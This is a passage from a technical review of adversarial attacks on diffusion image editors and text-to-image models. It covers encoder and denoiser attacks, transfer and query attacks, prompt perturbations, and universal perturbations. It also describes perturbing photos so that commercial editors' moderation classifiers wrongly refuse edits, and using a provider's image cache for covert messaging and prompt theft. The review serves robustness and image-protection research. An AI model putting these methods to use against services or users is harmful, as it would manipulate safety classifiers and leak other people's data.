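The models differ in more than the encoder, but training data, resolution and denoiser architecture don't fully explain the pattern. DiT and Guided Diffusion were both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and both work at 256 by 256 pixels, yet at 8/255 DiT's FID rose by 55 and Guided Diffusion's by 1. DiT's denoiser is a transformer, which splits its input into patches and relates them through attention. Guided Diffusion's is a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between stages of the same size. Architecture can't be the whole explanation,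 because Stable Diffusion also uses a U-Net and its output degraded the most.

The pixel-space edits changed a little. At 16/255, the LPIPS perceptual distance between Guided Diffusion's edits and the originals rose from 0.21 to 0.26, compared with a rise from 0.22 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The result for DeepFloyd's second stage is weaker evidence, because that stage enlarges a 64 by 64 guide picture, which Xue and Chen left unperturbed. The denoiser therefore had a clean small copy of the image to work from.

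They also tried two stronger attacks: PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and a newer one that pulls the denoiser's output toward a fixed target. Neither worked on pixel-space models. Xue and Chen concluded that the earlier successes were specific to latent diffusion models, and then used pixel-space models as purifiers.

### Experiments that seem to blame the denoiser

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They attacked eight modules of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn, looking each time for the perturbation that moved that module's output as far as possible:

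$$\max_{\delta}\;\|f^m(x+\delta,p)-f^m(x,p)\|\quad\text{with every pixel change at most } 0.1$$

Here $f^m$ is the output of module $m$ and $p$ is the prompt. They ran 15 iterations per image with a fixed random seed. Besides FID, they reported a CLIP score, which measures how well the edited picture matches the prompt, so a lower score means a more disrupted edit.

| Module the attack targets | CLIP score | FID |
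|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.7 | 168 |
| Random noise instead of an attack | 34.2 | 179 |
| Encoder | 33.8 | 173 |
| Denoiser: residual blocks | 29.9 | 206 |
| Denoiser: self-attention | 32.4 | 206 |
| Denoiser: cross-attention | 34.5 | 171 |
| Layer just before the decoder | 33.2 | 203 |
| Decoder | 34.1 | 184 |

The residual blocks, which are convolutional layers that add their output to their input, were the most vulnerable module. Attacking the encoder was barely more effective than adding random noise when measured by CLIP score, and less effective when measured by FID.

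However, these perturbations all change the photograph, so they all pass through the encoder. An attack aimed at the residual blocks can succeed by making the encoder send them a corrupted code. The experiment therefore ranks modules by how useful they are as targets, not by how fragile they are. For example, the layer just before the decoder was a better target than the encoder, although a perturbation can reach it only through the encoder and the denoiser.

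The encoder attack in this experiment also seems to have been weak. It pushed the code away from its original value for 15 iterations, whereas PhotoGuard's encoder attack pulls the code toward a chosen target and clearly outperformed random noise when Salman and colleagues tested it. The CLIP score also disadvantages encoder attacks because it measures how well an edit follows the prompt, so a badly distorted picture can still score well. PhotoGuard's distorted edit, which showed tennis spectators still in their wedding suits, would presumably have scored fairly well.

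The ranking changes with other editors. When the model repainted only part of a photograph, the CLIP score fell from 34.4 without an attack to 33.0 when the attack targeted the encoder and 33.4 when it targeted the residual blocks. With InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures according to written instructions, targeting the denoiser lowered the CLIP score more, but targeting the encoder gave a higher FID (181 against 176).

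So I see no real conflict between these results and those of Xue and colleagues.

A loss that targets the denoiser can find better perturbations even if those perturbations mostly disrupt the encoder. Applying the same loss directly to the latent code would separate the encoder's effect from the denoiser's. The perturbation budgets also differ. A budget of 0.1 is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 13/255 if they run from −1 to 1.

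### Attacking features inside a pixel-space denoiser

The more serious challenge comes from a pixel-space attack, since there is no encoder to blame. Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, ignored the denoiser's final error and targeted the features in the middle of its U-Net, where the image is at its smallest. Their method, AtkPDM, adds the same kind of noise to the clean and altered images and pushes the two sets of features apart:

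$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_t\,W_2\big(U_{\text{mid}}(x_t),\,U_{\text{mid}}(x'_t)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad L_{\text{fidelity}}(x,x')\le b$$

$U_{\text{mid}}$ gives the middle features, $x'$ is the altered image, and $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the features are treated as Gaussian, this distance has the same formula as FID, apart from a square root. The attack disrupted SDEdit on pixel-space models of churches, cats and faces, and on DeepFloyd IF.

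A measurement by Yang and colleagues suggests why this target works better. They ran the ordinary noise-prediction attack on a pixel-space denoiser and compared the denoiser's features for clean and altered images, block by block. The features hardly differed in the shrinking half of the U-Net or in the middle, which AtkPDM deliberately disturbs. The difference peaked partway through the enlarging half and then faded before the output. Yang and colleagues think the shortcuts may be responsible, because they feed the later blocks early features that the perturbation has barely changed.

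AtkPDM also limits changes to the image more loosely. $L_{\text{fidelity}}$ compares the two images using the features of an image classifier, so it sets no fixed cap on the change to any single pixel. In the full version of the method, the attacker encodes the photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, alters the encoding and decodes it again, which can shift textures and edges in ways that a per-pixel budget of 8/255 would rule out. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their altered images don't yet look as good as those made against latent models. When they used the ordinary noise-prediction loss under the same kind of limit, it disrupted the edits even more than AtkPDM did but badly damaged the photographs.

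Shih and colleagues describe pixel-space diffusion as resistant to pixel-level attacks but susceptible to "perceptual level" ones. This is consistent with Xue and Chen's measurements but contradicts their broader claim that pixel-space models are robust. It is harder to tell how much of AtkPDM's success comes from its loss and how much from its looser limit. Testing the feature loss with a cap of 8/255 on every pixel would help.

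### Does noise hide the perturbation?

Xue and Chen attribute the robustness of pixel-space models partly to the noise. The perturbation reaches the denoiser mixed with Gaussian noise, which the denoiser has learned to handle at every strength.

At a single pixel, the noise is much larger than the perturbation. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 of the full range becomes 16/255, or 0.063. At the step where $a_t = 0.5$, the formula for $x_t$ multiplies both the image and the noise by about 0.71. The perturbation then contributes 0.044 to each value, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, about 16 times as large.

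But the perturbation is a coordinated pattern, while the noise is independent from one value to the next. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If we multiply each value by +1 or −1, according to the sign of the perturbation there, and add up the results, the perturbation contributes $196{,}608 \times 0.044$, or about 8,700. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of $0.71 \times \sqrt{196{,}608}$, or about 314. Along this direction, the perturbation is about 28 times the standard deviation of the noise.

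More generally, its size in standard deviations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}}\;\|\delta\|,$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, $a_t$ reaches 0.5 at about step 260. At step 500 the perturbation is still about 8 standard deviations, and it doesn't fall below one until about step 810 of 1,000.

A denoiser has no advance information about the pattern and no clean copy for comparison, so it won't necessarily respond to the pattern. But the attacker chooses the pattern and needs only one direction that the denoiser responds to strongly, so added noise alone can't explain the robustness. More plausibly, the denoiser learns in training to discard patterns that don't belong in a natural image, whether or not they are random. Kang and colleagues used DiffAttack to fool classifiers that received only purified images,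 which shows that useful traces of a perturbation can survive purification.

Randomness also makes the attacker's job harder in another way. Yang and colleagues purified clean and perturbed copies of an image many times with fresh noise. The purified versions differed from one another far more than the clean copy differed from the perturbed one. Because the denoiser redraws fine detail on every run, an attacker is unlikely to get a precise pattern through intact.

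They give three reasons why a perturbation that must defeat purification is harder to make than one that disrupts personalization. First, a pixel-space purifier has no fragile encoder. Second, its parameters are frozen, so the altered images can't corrupt it through training, as they can with DreamBooth. Third, purification adds only a little noise, so it skips the high-noise steps where a diffusion model determines a picture's overall structure, and the attacker can affect texture but not layout.

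Yang and colleagues designed an attack, AntiPure, around these limits. It strengthens high-frequency detail in the denoiser's predicted clean image and makes the denoiser respond similarly at different timesteps. They purified protected face photographs and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth. As the number of purification passes rose from 10 to 40, the FID of the generated faces fell from 125 to 77 with Anti-DreamBooth's perturbations but rose from 54 to 78 with AntiPure's. After 40 passes, the generated faces had a similarity to the real person of 0.60 with AntiPure and 0.64 with Anti-DreamBooth, compared with 0.69 when the model was fine-tuned on unprotected, unpurified photographs. An attack can evidently disrupt the pixel-space denoiser, but in this experiment the generated faces kept most of the person's likeness.

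### Attention in newer editors

FLUX.1 Kontext complicates both explanations. It has an encoder and adds no noise to the source photograph, which should make it easy to attack. But when Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, raised its flow-matching loss with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the edits showed only mild blur and lighting artifacts. On photographs from VGGFace2, the similarity between the edited face and the original fell from 0.78 to 0.60, leaving the person recognizable.

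Kontext's denoiser is a transformer, so information from the photograph reaches the new image through attention. Each position in the new image (a query) assigns weights to every position in the combined sequence of text, new image and photograph (the keys). When Shen and colleagues removed the attention from the new image to the photograph during generation, the output followed the prompt alone and no longer resembled the person.

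DeContext tries to get the same effect by altering only the photograph. It minimizes the average share of attention that the new image gives to the source:

$$r = \underset{q,\,h,\,b}{\text{average}}\;\Big(\sum_{k\in C} A^{(h,b)}_{qk}\Big)$$

$A_{qk}$ is the weight that query $q$ gives to key $k$, and $C$ is the set of positions in the photograph. The average runs over every position $q$ in the new image, every attention head $h$ (each head computes its own set of weights) and every block $b$ of the network. If a query spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 positions, 400 of them in the photograph, the photograph's share is 0.4.

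Each of the 800 iterations draws random noise and one of 60 editing prompts, so the perturbation doesn't depend on a particular request. The attack uses only the noisiest timesteps, from 980 to 1,000, because the photograph has most influence early in denoising. It also concentrates on the blocks that rely most on the photograph. In one comparison, targeting roughly the first 25 of Kontext's 38 "single" blocks reduced face similarity to 0.13, while targeting all 19 "double" blocks, which come earlier in the model, reduced it only to 0.52.

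In the main test, DeContext reduced face similarity to 0.16 on VGGFace2 and 0.12 on CelebA-HQ. A detector still found a face in every picture, but it was generally someone else's. The pictures also stayed realistic, with an FID on VGGFace2 of 211, compared with 200 for edits of clean photographs. The ordinary loss attack reduced image quality more, raising the FID to 254, but left the person recognizable. Anyone protecting a portrait would presumably prefer DeContext's result, although it would rank as the weaker attack by FID.

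DeContext also worked on Step1X-Edit, another transformer-based editor, where it reduced face similarity from 0.62 to 0.13. Attacks on other editors may also be weak because their losses don't match how the editor uses the photograph. Some editors first run the photograph backward through the denoiser to find noise that would regenerate it, then denoise again under a new prompt. Hong and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, attribute the weakness of AdvDM and PhotoGuard against these editors to losses that don't match this path, and they attack the path itself.

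Kontext's encoder could still be a weak point. DeContext's perturbation has to pass through the encoder, which may amplify it before it reaches the attention layers, as Xue and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion. Shen and colleagues' main comparison ran the older protection methods on the older models they were designed for, so it doesn't show how well a direct attack on Kontext's encoder would work.

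## Attacks without access to the model: queries and transfer

An attacker without a model's weights has to use a query attack or a transfer attack. Researchers developed both for classifiers, and both are harder to carry out against image generators.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

Suppose the attacker can calculate a loss $L(x)$ from the output alone, for example the distance between the edited picture and a plain gray one. To find out how pixel value $i$ affects the loss, they submit the image twice, once with that value raised by $h$ and once with it lowered by $h$:

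$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 at value $i$ and 0 elsewhere. If the two losses are 0.530 and 0.524 and $h$ is 0.01, the estimate is 0.3. For a color image of 512 by 512 pixels, one full gradient takes 1,572,864 queries, two for each of the 786,432 values. Commercial image editors take about 15 to 30 seconds per request, according to *MIRAGE*. Even at 15 seconds, a single gradient would take nine months, and projected gradient descent needs a new one at every iteration.

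Attackers can reduce the cost by changing all the pixels at once. They draw $n$ patterns $u_j$ of Gaussian noise, measure the slope along each one and average:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+h\,u_j)-L(x-h\,u_j)}{2h}\;u_j$$

For small $h$, this estimate averages to the true gradient over many draws. With 50 patterns, an iteration takes 100 queries, so 100 iterations take 10,000 queries, or about 42 hours at 15 seconds each. For an image of this size, each iteration's estimate has a cosine similarity to the true gradient of only about $\sqrt{50/786{,}432}$, or 0.008, and the attack makes progress only because the errors partly cancel over many iterations. Even against classifiers, such methods typically need thousands to tens of thousands of queries. *MIRAGE* puts their cost on a commercial editor at more than $50 per image.

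Random outputs increase the number of queries an attack needs. A classifier normally gives the same scores every time for the same image, but a diffusion model starts each run from new noise. If the loss varies between runs with standard deviation $s$, the two-query estimate has an error of $s/(\sqrt{2}\,h)$. With $s$ = 0.02 and $h$ = 0.01, the error is 1.4, nearly five times the slope of 0.3 in the example above. Reducing it to 0.14 takes 100 repetitions, or 200 queries for a single direction. A larger $h$ also reduces the error, but the estimate then gives the average slope over a wider range instead of the slope at the image itself. Fixing the random seed removes the variation between runs, if the service allows it.

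The lack of a correct label is also a bigger problem without access to the model. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* got around it by attacking features inside the network, which someone who sees only finished pictures can't do. For prompts, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProTIP* that a yes-or-no or worst-case test can't show how robust a model is in general, so they define robustness as a probability.

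### Prompts that produce the wrong picture

Prompts are much shorter than images, so an attacker has fewer possible changes to search. These changes can be as ordinary as the typos, lookalike characters and phonetic misspellings in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023). An attacker can test many of them without generating an image, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with a publicly available CLIP text encoder.

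Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CAHS-Attack*, used that encoder to look for an altered prompt whose CLIP vector is as different as possible from the original's. Their search first changes three characters, keeping the variants that reduce the similarity most, then tries combinations of three more characters at the end of the prompt. It uses no gradients and queries only the text encoder, which is fast and free to run. Stable Diffusion runs only after the search is over, and the altered prompt works on it because it contains the same encoder.

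On short prompts of the form "A photo of" followed by an object, the attack raised the FID from 18.5 to 118.9 and lowered the CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.149. The strongest competing attack reached an FID of only 31.3. On longer prompts, the FID rose from 18.0 to 79.3 and the CLIP score fell from 0.318 to 0.253. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) offers a simple way to express such results:

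$$\text{robustness} = \left(1-\frac{|\text{CLIP}_{\text{original}}-\text{CLIP}_{\text{altered}}|}{\text{CLIP}_{\text{original}}}\right)\times 100\%$$

By this formula, Stable Diffusion's robustness to the attack is 53 percent on short prompts and 80 percent on long ones. The model is probably more robust on long prompts because the undamaged words still describe much of the picture.

The second stage of the search adds little for its complexity. Changing three characters without adding any gave an FID of 65.6 on short prompts. Adding three fixed characters, such as "###", raised it to 110.8, and searching for the best three raised it only slightly more.

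The comparison with other attacks also needs care. *Gradient-based Automatic Attack of Text-to-Image Model*, a master's thesis, reports success rates of 91.1 percent on short prompts and 81.2 percent on long ones for a method called ATM. When Xia and colleagues ran ATM, it barely affected the pictures, and on long prompts the CLIP score rose slightly. But ATM has to make the requested subject disappear without altering the word for it, while the newer attack has a much easier task because it can change the word itself, for example from "bicycle" to "bic)cle".

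A benchmark that runs many attacks on many systems avoids some of these problems. In *RT2I-Bench*, Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2026) found that the most effective attacks succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on most of the text-to-image systems they tested. They also assembled 1,439 prompts that make a wide range of systems produce pictures that don't match the request or that show something the attacker chose, and 173 that make them produce toxic images. But they deliberately collected strong attacks, so the success rates don't indicate how often an ordinary typing error ruins a picture.

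Xia and colleagues attribute Stable Diffusion's fragility to CLIP. If they are right, generators with other text encoders should resist the same prompts better. Stable Diffusion 3 would be a good test because it combines two CLIP encoders with the T5 language model, but Xia and colleagues tested only version 1.4.

### What makes a perturbation transfer

When an attacker moves each pixel value by a step $s$ according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient, the loss on the target changes by about

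$$\Delta L \approx s\sum_i g_i^{\text{target}}\;\text{sign}\big(g_i^{\text{surrogate}}\big).$$

Suppose the two gradients have the same sign at a share $p$ of the values, and that agreement is no more common where the target's gradient is large. The loss then rises $2p-1$ times as much as it would with full access to the target. At 60 percent agreement it rises a fifth as much, and at 50 percent it doesn't rise at all.

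Perturbations should therefore transfer much better between models that share an encoder. PhotoGuard's encoder attack should transfer almost perfectly, because its gradient is identical on every model with that encoder. If similar training data were enough to create common weaknesses, perturbations would also transfer between models with different encoders, and perhaps from diffusion models to GANs.

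*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* tested transfer among InstructPix2Pix and three versions of Stable Diffusion, which all use essentially the same image encoder. The table shows how far the CLIP score fell below its value for unperturbed photographs when the attack targeted the denoiser's residual blocks.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on 1.4 | Tested on 1.5 | Tested on 2.1 | Tested on InstructPix2Pix |
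|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Random noise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked nearly as well on version 2.1 as those made on 2.1 itself, but perturbations made on 2.1 were little better than random noise on 1.5. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* concludes that version 2 inherited the defects of version 1 and added new ones. This conclusion assumes that each version continues the training of the previous one, but the developers of version 2 trained its denoiser from scratch with a new text encoder.

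The asymmetry in the table must instead come from the denoisers, because attacks on the shared image encoder transferred almost completely in both directions. These perturbations lowered version 2.1's CLIP score to 30.65 when computed on 1.5 and to 30.62 when computed on 2.1 itself. In the other direction the damage was smaller, with scores on 1.5 of 33.84 and 33.82. Perturbations fitted to 2.1's denoiser may depend on details that the older models lack.

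Perturbations transferred better to a different prompt than to a different model. Those computed for one prompt gave a CLIP score of 28.3 when version 1.5 edited the photograph under another prompt, compared with 29.9 under the original.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, tried to improve transfer by looking for perturbations in flat regions of the loss. If the loss changes steeply around a perturbation, a small difference between models may make the perturbation fail. Their method, TDAE, penalizes the length of the gradient, which it estimates with a finite difference along the gradient. It also periodically adjusts the prompt's vectors to undo the perturbation's protection, then strengthens the perturbation against the adjusted prompt.

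TDAE improved transfer modestly. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, computed on InstructPix2Pix and tested on Stable Diffusion 3, produced an LPIPS distance of 0.245 between edits of protected and original photographs. TDAE raised this to 0.275. Computing the attack directly on Stable Diffusion 3 gave 0.392, so TDAE recovered about a fifth of the distance lost in transfer.

### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer models and a GAN

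*BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer to models that differ more from the surrogate. BlurGuard uses PhotoGuard's encoder loss but blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each region of the photograph, so that its mix of fine and coarse detail looks more natural. Kim and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a budget of 16/255. The FIDs below compare edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals. "Other methods" are PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist and the score-distillation shortcut, whose perturbations were also computed on version 1.4.

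| Model that edits the photographs | BlurGuard, computed on 1.4 | BlurGuard, computed on the target | Other methods, computed on 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 153 | 154 | 134–151 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 118 | 125 | 98–120 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 85 | 59–73 |

The result for version 2.1 is expected because the encoder is shared. The others are more surprising because Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 have new encoders that turn each 8 by 8 patch into 16 numbers instead of four. Taken at face value, the table suggests that separately trained encoders share many weaknesses, perhaps because they learn to compress similar photographs in similar ways.

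However, the comparison lacks an important baseline, the FID for original photographs put through the same purification. Kim and colleagues ran the protected photographs through seven purification methods and reported the worst case for the protection. Purification alters a photograph, and therefore the edit, even when there is no perturbation to remove, so we can't tell how much of the 118 or 74 comes from the perturbation. The test set also has only 80 images, which makes FIDs unreliable.

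Kim and colleagues also tested BlurGuard and the other methods on SimSwap, a GAN that replaces one person's face with another's. BlurGuard hardly changed the swapped faces, although its FID was 32, compared with 14 to 25 for the other methods, which Kim and colleagues call strong performance. The structural similarity to swaps made from unprotected photographs was 0.98, where 1 means identical, and the LPIPS distance was 0.03. BlurGuard's perturbation was designed for Stable Diffusion's encoder, which SimSwap doesn't contain.

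### Making a commercial editor refuse

Commercial editors may have encoders unlike those of any public model. *MIRAGE* tested protections on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. PhotoGuard, BlurGuard and TDAE, all computed on a small open FLUX.2 model, ruined that model's edits but almost never those of the commercial services.

MIRAGE instead targets the moderation that these services apply before they return a picture. It perturbs an innocent photograph until public image-recognition models classify it as similar to sexually explicit material, so that the service's own classifier may make the same mistake and refuse the edit. The attack maximizes the average similarity over eight CLIP-style models, along with other image encoders and open moderation models. It uses both the whole photograph and the small patches that look most like the banned material.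 At a budget of 8/255, including the patches raised Grok's refusal rate from 17 to 75 percent. At 16/255, all three services refused more than 88 percent of requests, whatever the requested edit.

Transfer is easier here because moderation is a classification problem. Different companies try to recognize much the same content, and refusing a harmless edit does a provider less harm than producing an illegal one. *MIRAGE* also reports results for a query attack, Square Attack, which did worse. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise a score, in this case the score from OpenAI's public moderation service. The resulting photographs led OpenAI's editor to refuse some requests but had no such effect on the other companies' editors.

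The refusals show that a perturbation can survive a commercial service's unknown processing and change what the service does. They are not evidence about the diffusion model behind the service, which may never have received the photograph. PhotoGuard's failure also doesn't prove that the commercial generators are robust, since the surrogate may have been too different from them.

Such results can also become outdated quickly. Success against Grok changed markedly between early and mid-June 2026, apparently because xAI had updated its system without announcing it, and the final figures come from a rerun on June 10. A provider can change its moderation at any time, and the owner of a photograph can't update the protection on copies that other people have already saved. Cropping or compressing the photograph left most of the protection in place, but anyone who edits it with a model on their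 own computer avoids the moderation. A platform where the owner posts the photograph could also make the same mistake and remove it.

Attackers can also steer commercial image editors with almost no computation. In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) hid a faint Mercedes-Benz logo in pictures by shifting the pixel values inside its outline by 2 out of 255, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to add a car. The logo appeared in 45 percent of the edits when the background was plain, but in 1 percent when it was detailed. When they asked for a laptop instead, the logo appeared in 3 percent of the edits, even on plain backgrounds.

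They then tried six patterns at a strength of 5 out of 255, using plain backgrounds and related requests. Volunteers overlooked 70 to 88 percent of the patterns, depending on the design. When the pattern was overlooked, Gemini rendered it 47 percentage points more often than it did without any cue. In these cases the editor used a detail in the picture to fill in something the user left open, which is arguably what it should do. The low rate on detailed backgrounds suggests that most ordinary photographs would be poor carriers.

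### Attacks on cached images

A service can leak information through the way it saves computation, even if nobody tampers with the model. Some systems keep an "approximate cache" of partly denoised images. When a new prompt is similar enough to an earlier one, the system starts from the stored image and skips up to half of the denoising steps. In *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Sun, Jie and Liu (2025) built a copy of NIRVANA, Adobe's caching system, and attacked it over the internet as ordinary users.

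Reusing a stored image speeds up generation and affects the content of the result. On a fast graphics processor, skipping a tenth of the steps saved 0.92 seconds with FLUX and 0.48 seconds with Stable Diffusion 3, savings large enough to detect from more than 600 kilometers away. Two pictures that start from the same stored image tend to look alike, because the early steps have already fixed the layout.

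This allows two people to exchange secret messages through the service. To send a 1, the sender requests a picture of a dog and includes a rare word in the prompt; to send a 0, the sender makes no request. The receiver later submits a prompt with the same rare word but no mention of a dog. A quick response with a dog in the picture means 1. With FLUX, the receiver read 97.8 percent of the bits correctly, and the stored images lasted up to 44 hours in a replay of real user traffic. Sending and receiving take about 18 seconds per bit, so the method suits only very short messages.

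Other users' prompts can leak too. The attacker submits many varied prompts, groups those that seem to have reused the same stored image, and trains a small language model to reconstruct the prompt behind it. The attack took a median of 4,385 requests per stolen prompt, or about 12 hours if sent one at a time. The reconstructions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.75 to 0.81 to the originals, only modestly above the 0.67 or so that a simple baseline scored and the roughly 0.65 that the cache requires for a match. On BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, they scored only 0.20 to 0.25. An attacker would therefore learn the subject and style of a prompt but rarely its exact words.

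An attacker can also add a brand's logo to a stolen prompt and submit it, so that the cache stores an image containing the logo. In tests with a million real prompts and six logos, 3,646 requests to FLUX reused one of these images, and the logo was visible in 2,104 of the results. More requests to Stable Diffusion 3 reused one (4,931), but the logo was visible in only 1,360 of the results.

These attacks exploit the cache without changing the model's weights. They work because diffusion models generate images in stages; a GAN has no partly denoised image to store. Sun and colleagues didn't attack a live service, and they informed NIRVANA's developers of the risks. They suggest that operators choose at random among several similar stored images, filter logos out of the cache, and slow down or block users who send unusually many requests.

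## Universal perturbations and what generators share

PhotoGuard, AdvDM and most other protections run a new search for every photograph. A universal adversarial perturbation avoids this because it is one fixed pattern that can be added to any picture. A pattern that disrupts one editing model on every photograph may still fail against another model, while a perturbation fitted to a single photograph can disrupt several models. Both kinds of generality help to locate the weakness, because a pattern that works on any image must exploit something the model does to all images, and one that works on several models must exploit something they have in common.

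### One pattern for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for image classifiers. If $k(x)$ is the label a classifier gives to image $x$, they looked for a pattern $v$ with

$$\|v\|_\infty\le b\quad\text{and}\quad P_x\big(k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big)\ge q,$$

where $b$ is the perturbation budget and $q$ is the share of images whose label must change. The search starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images. If the current pattern already changes the label of image $x_i$, the program moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that does so,

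$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad k(x_i+v+r)\neq k(x_i),$$

adds it to $v$ and projects the result back into the budget. It repeats this over several passes until the pattern changes enough labels.

With a budget of 10/255 and 10,000 training images, a single pattern changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of new images, depending on which of six classifiers it targeted. A pattern computed on the classifier VGG-19 also changed 54 to 74 percent of labels on the other five, while one computed on GoogLeNet changed only 39 to 46 percent. Retraining a classifier on images that carried such patterns helped only a little, since a newly computed pattern still changed 76 percent of its labels, down from 94 percent.

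It is surprising that one pattern can do this, since each image has its own shortest route to a different label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the directions from many images to their nearest decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, lie close to a space of few dimensions. The blog post *universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports that, in this work, a random pattern drawn from that space changed 38 percent of labels, compared with 10 percent for an unrestricted random pattern.

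*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, a follow-up by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), proved two theorems about this. Suppose the boundary near each image is flat and one unit away, and the directions from the images to their boundaries all lie in a space of $m$ dimensions. A random pattern of length $\rho$ in that space extends about $\rho/\sqrt{m}$ along any one of those directions, so a length of around $\sqrt{m}$ reaches most of the boundaries. (An image counts as fooled if either the pattern or its negative changes the label.) Random noise spread over all $d$ pixel values needs a length of around $\sqrt{d}$. For a linear classifier with 1,000 labels and color images of 224 by 224 pixels, $m$ is 999 and $d$ is 150,528, so the two lengths are about 32 and 388.

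For deep networks, $m$ is usually larger than the number of labels, and the flat picture predicts bigger patterns than researchers find. The second theorem takes curvature into account. Along certain directions, shared by many images, the boundary bends around the image like the wall of a round room. If the room has a radius of 50 units and the nearest point of the wall is 1 unit away, a step of about 10 units sideways reaches the wall, whereas no sideways step would reach a flat one. A pattern can therefore work on an image without pointing toward its nearest boundary.

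The idea of shared directions carries over to generators, but the argument about curved boundaries has no direct counterpart because a generator has no labels. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes an encoder's output by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel value. If $J(x)$ amplifies similar directions for most images, one perturbation along those directions disturbs the encoder's output for most images. Such similarity is plausible for a convolutional encoder, which applies the same filters at every position of every image.

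The same approximation also reveals a limit. Suppose $J$ is the same for all images and the attacker wants to pull every code toward one target, as PhotoGuard does. With $\mu$ for the average code, the average squared distance that remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|\mathcal{E}(x)+J\delta-z_{\text{target}}\|^2=\|\mu+J\delta-z_{\text{target}}\|^2+\mathbb{E}_x\|\mathcal{E}(x)-\mu\|^2 .$$

The attacker can shrink the first term but not the second, which is the natural variation among codes. A fixed pattern shifts every code by the same amount, so unlike a perturbation computed for a single picture, it can't cancel what is particular to that picture.

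### Four face-editing GANs

In *CMUA-Watermark*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted one pattern that would protect any face from several editors. They attacked StarGAN, AGGAN, AttGAN and HiSD, four GANs that change attributes such as hair color or add glasses. As Ruiz and colleagues had done for single photographs, they made each edit differ as much as possible from the normal one, with a perturbation budget of about 0.05.

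Their procedure combines perturbations at two levels. For one GAN, it averages the signs of the gradients over a batch of faces, which favors changes that work on faces in general:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{sign}\,\nabla_{x_j}L\big(G(x_j+\delta_j),\,G(x_j)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent with $\bar g$ gives a perturbation $P$ for that GAN. The program blends it into the shared pattern $W$,

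$$W\leftarrow\alpha W+(1-\alpha)P,$$

and goes on to the next GAN with the blended pattern as its starting point. The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the old pattern survives.

Because the attack uses only signs, a GAN's influence on the shared pattern depends heavily on its step size. Huang and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose a separate step size for each GAN. The table gives the share of the 19,962 faces in the CelebA test set that each version protected.

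| Version | StarGAN | AGGAN | AttGAN | HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projected gradient descent | 84.5% | 99.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Blending only | 27% | 92% | 82.5% | 0% |
| Chosen step sizes only | 99.0% | 100% | 20.4% | 5.0% |
| Both | 100% | 99.9% | 87.1% | 99.9% |

The final pattern needed only 128 training faces, and it worked about as well on a second collection of photographs, with success rates from 94 to 100 percent. But the success measure is generous. Huang and colleagues looked only at pixels that the normal edit changes strongly, and counted a face as protected if the average difference there exceeded 0.05. By that measure the pattern almost always disrupts AGGAN's edits, yet a detector meant to tell live faces from fakes still accepted 56 percent of the disrupted edits with high confidence, compared with 66 percent of the normal ones. The result for HiSD is much more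 convincing, as the share fell from 63 to 4 percent.

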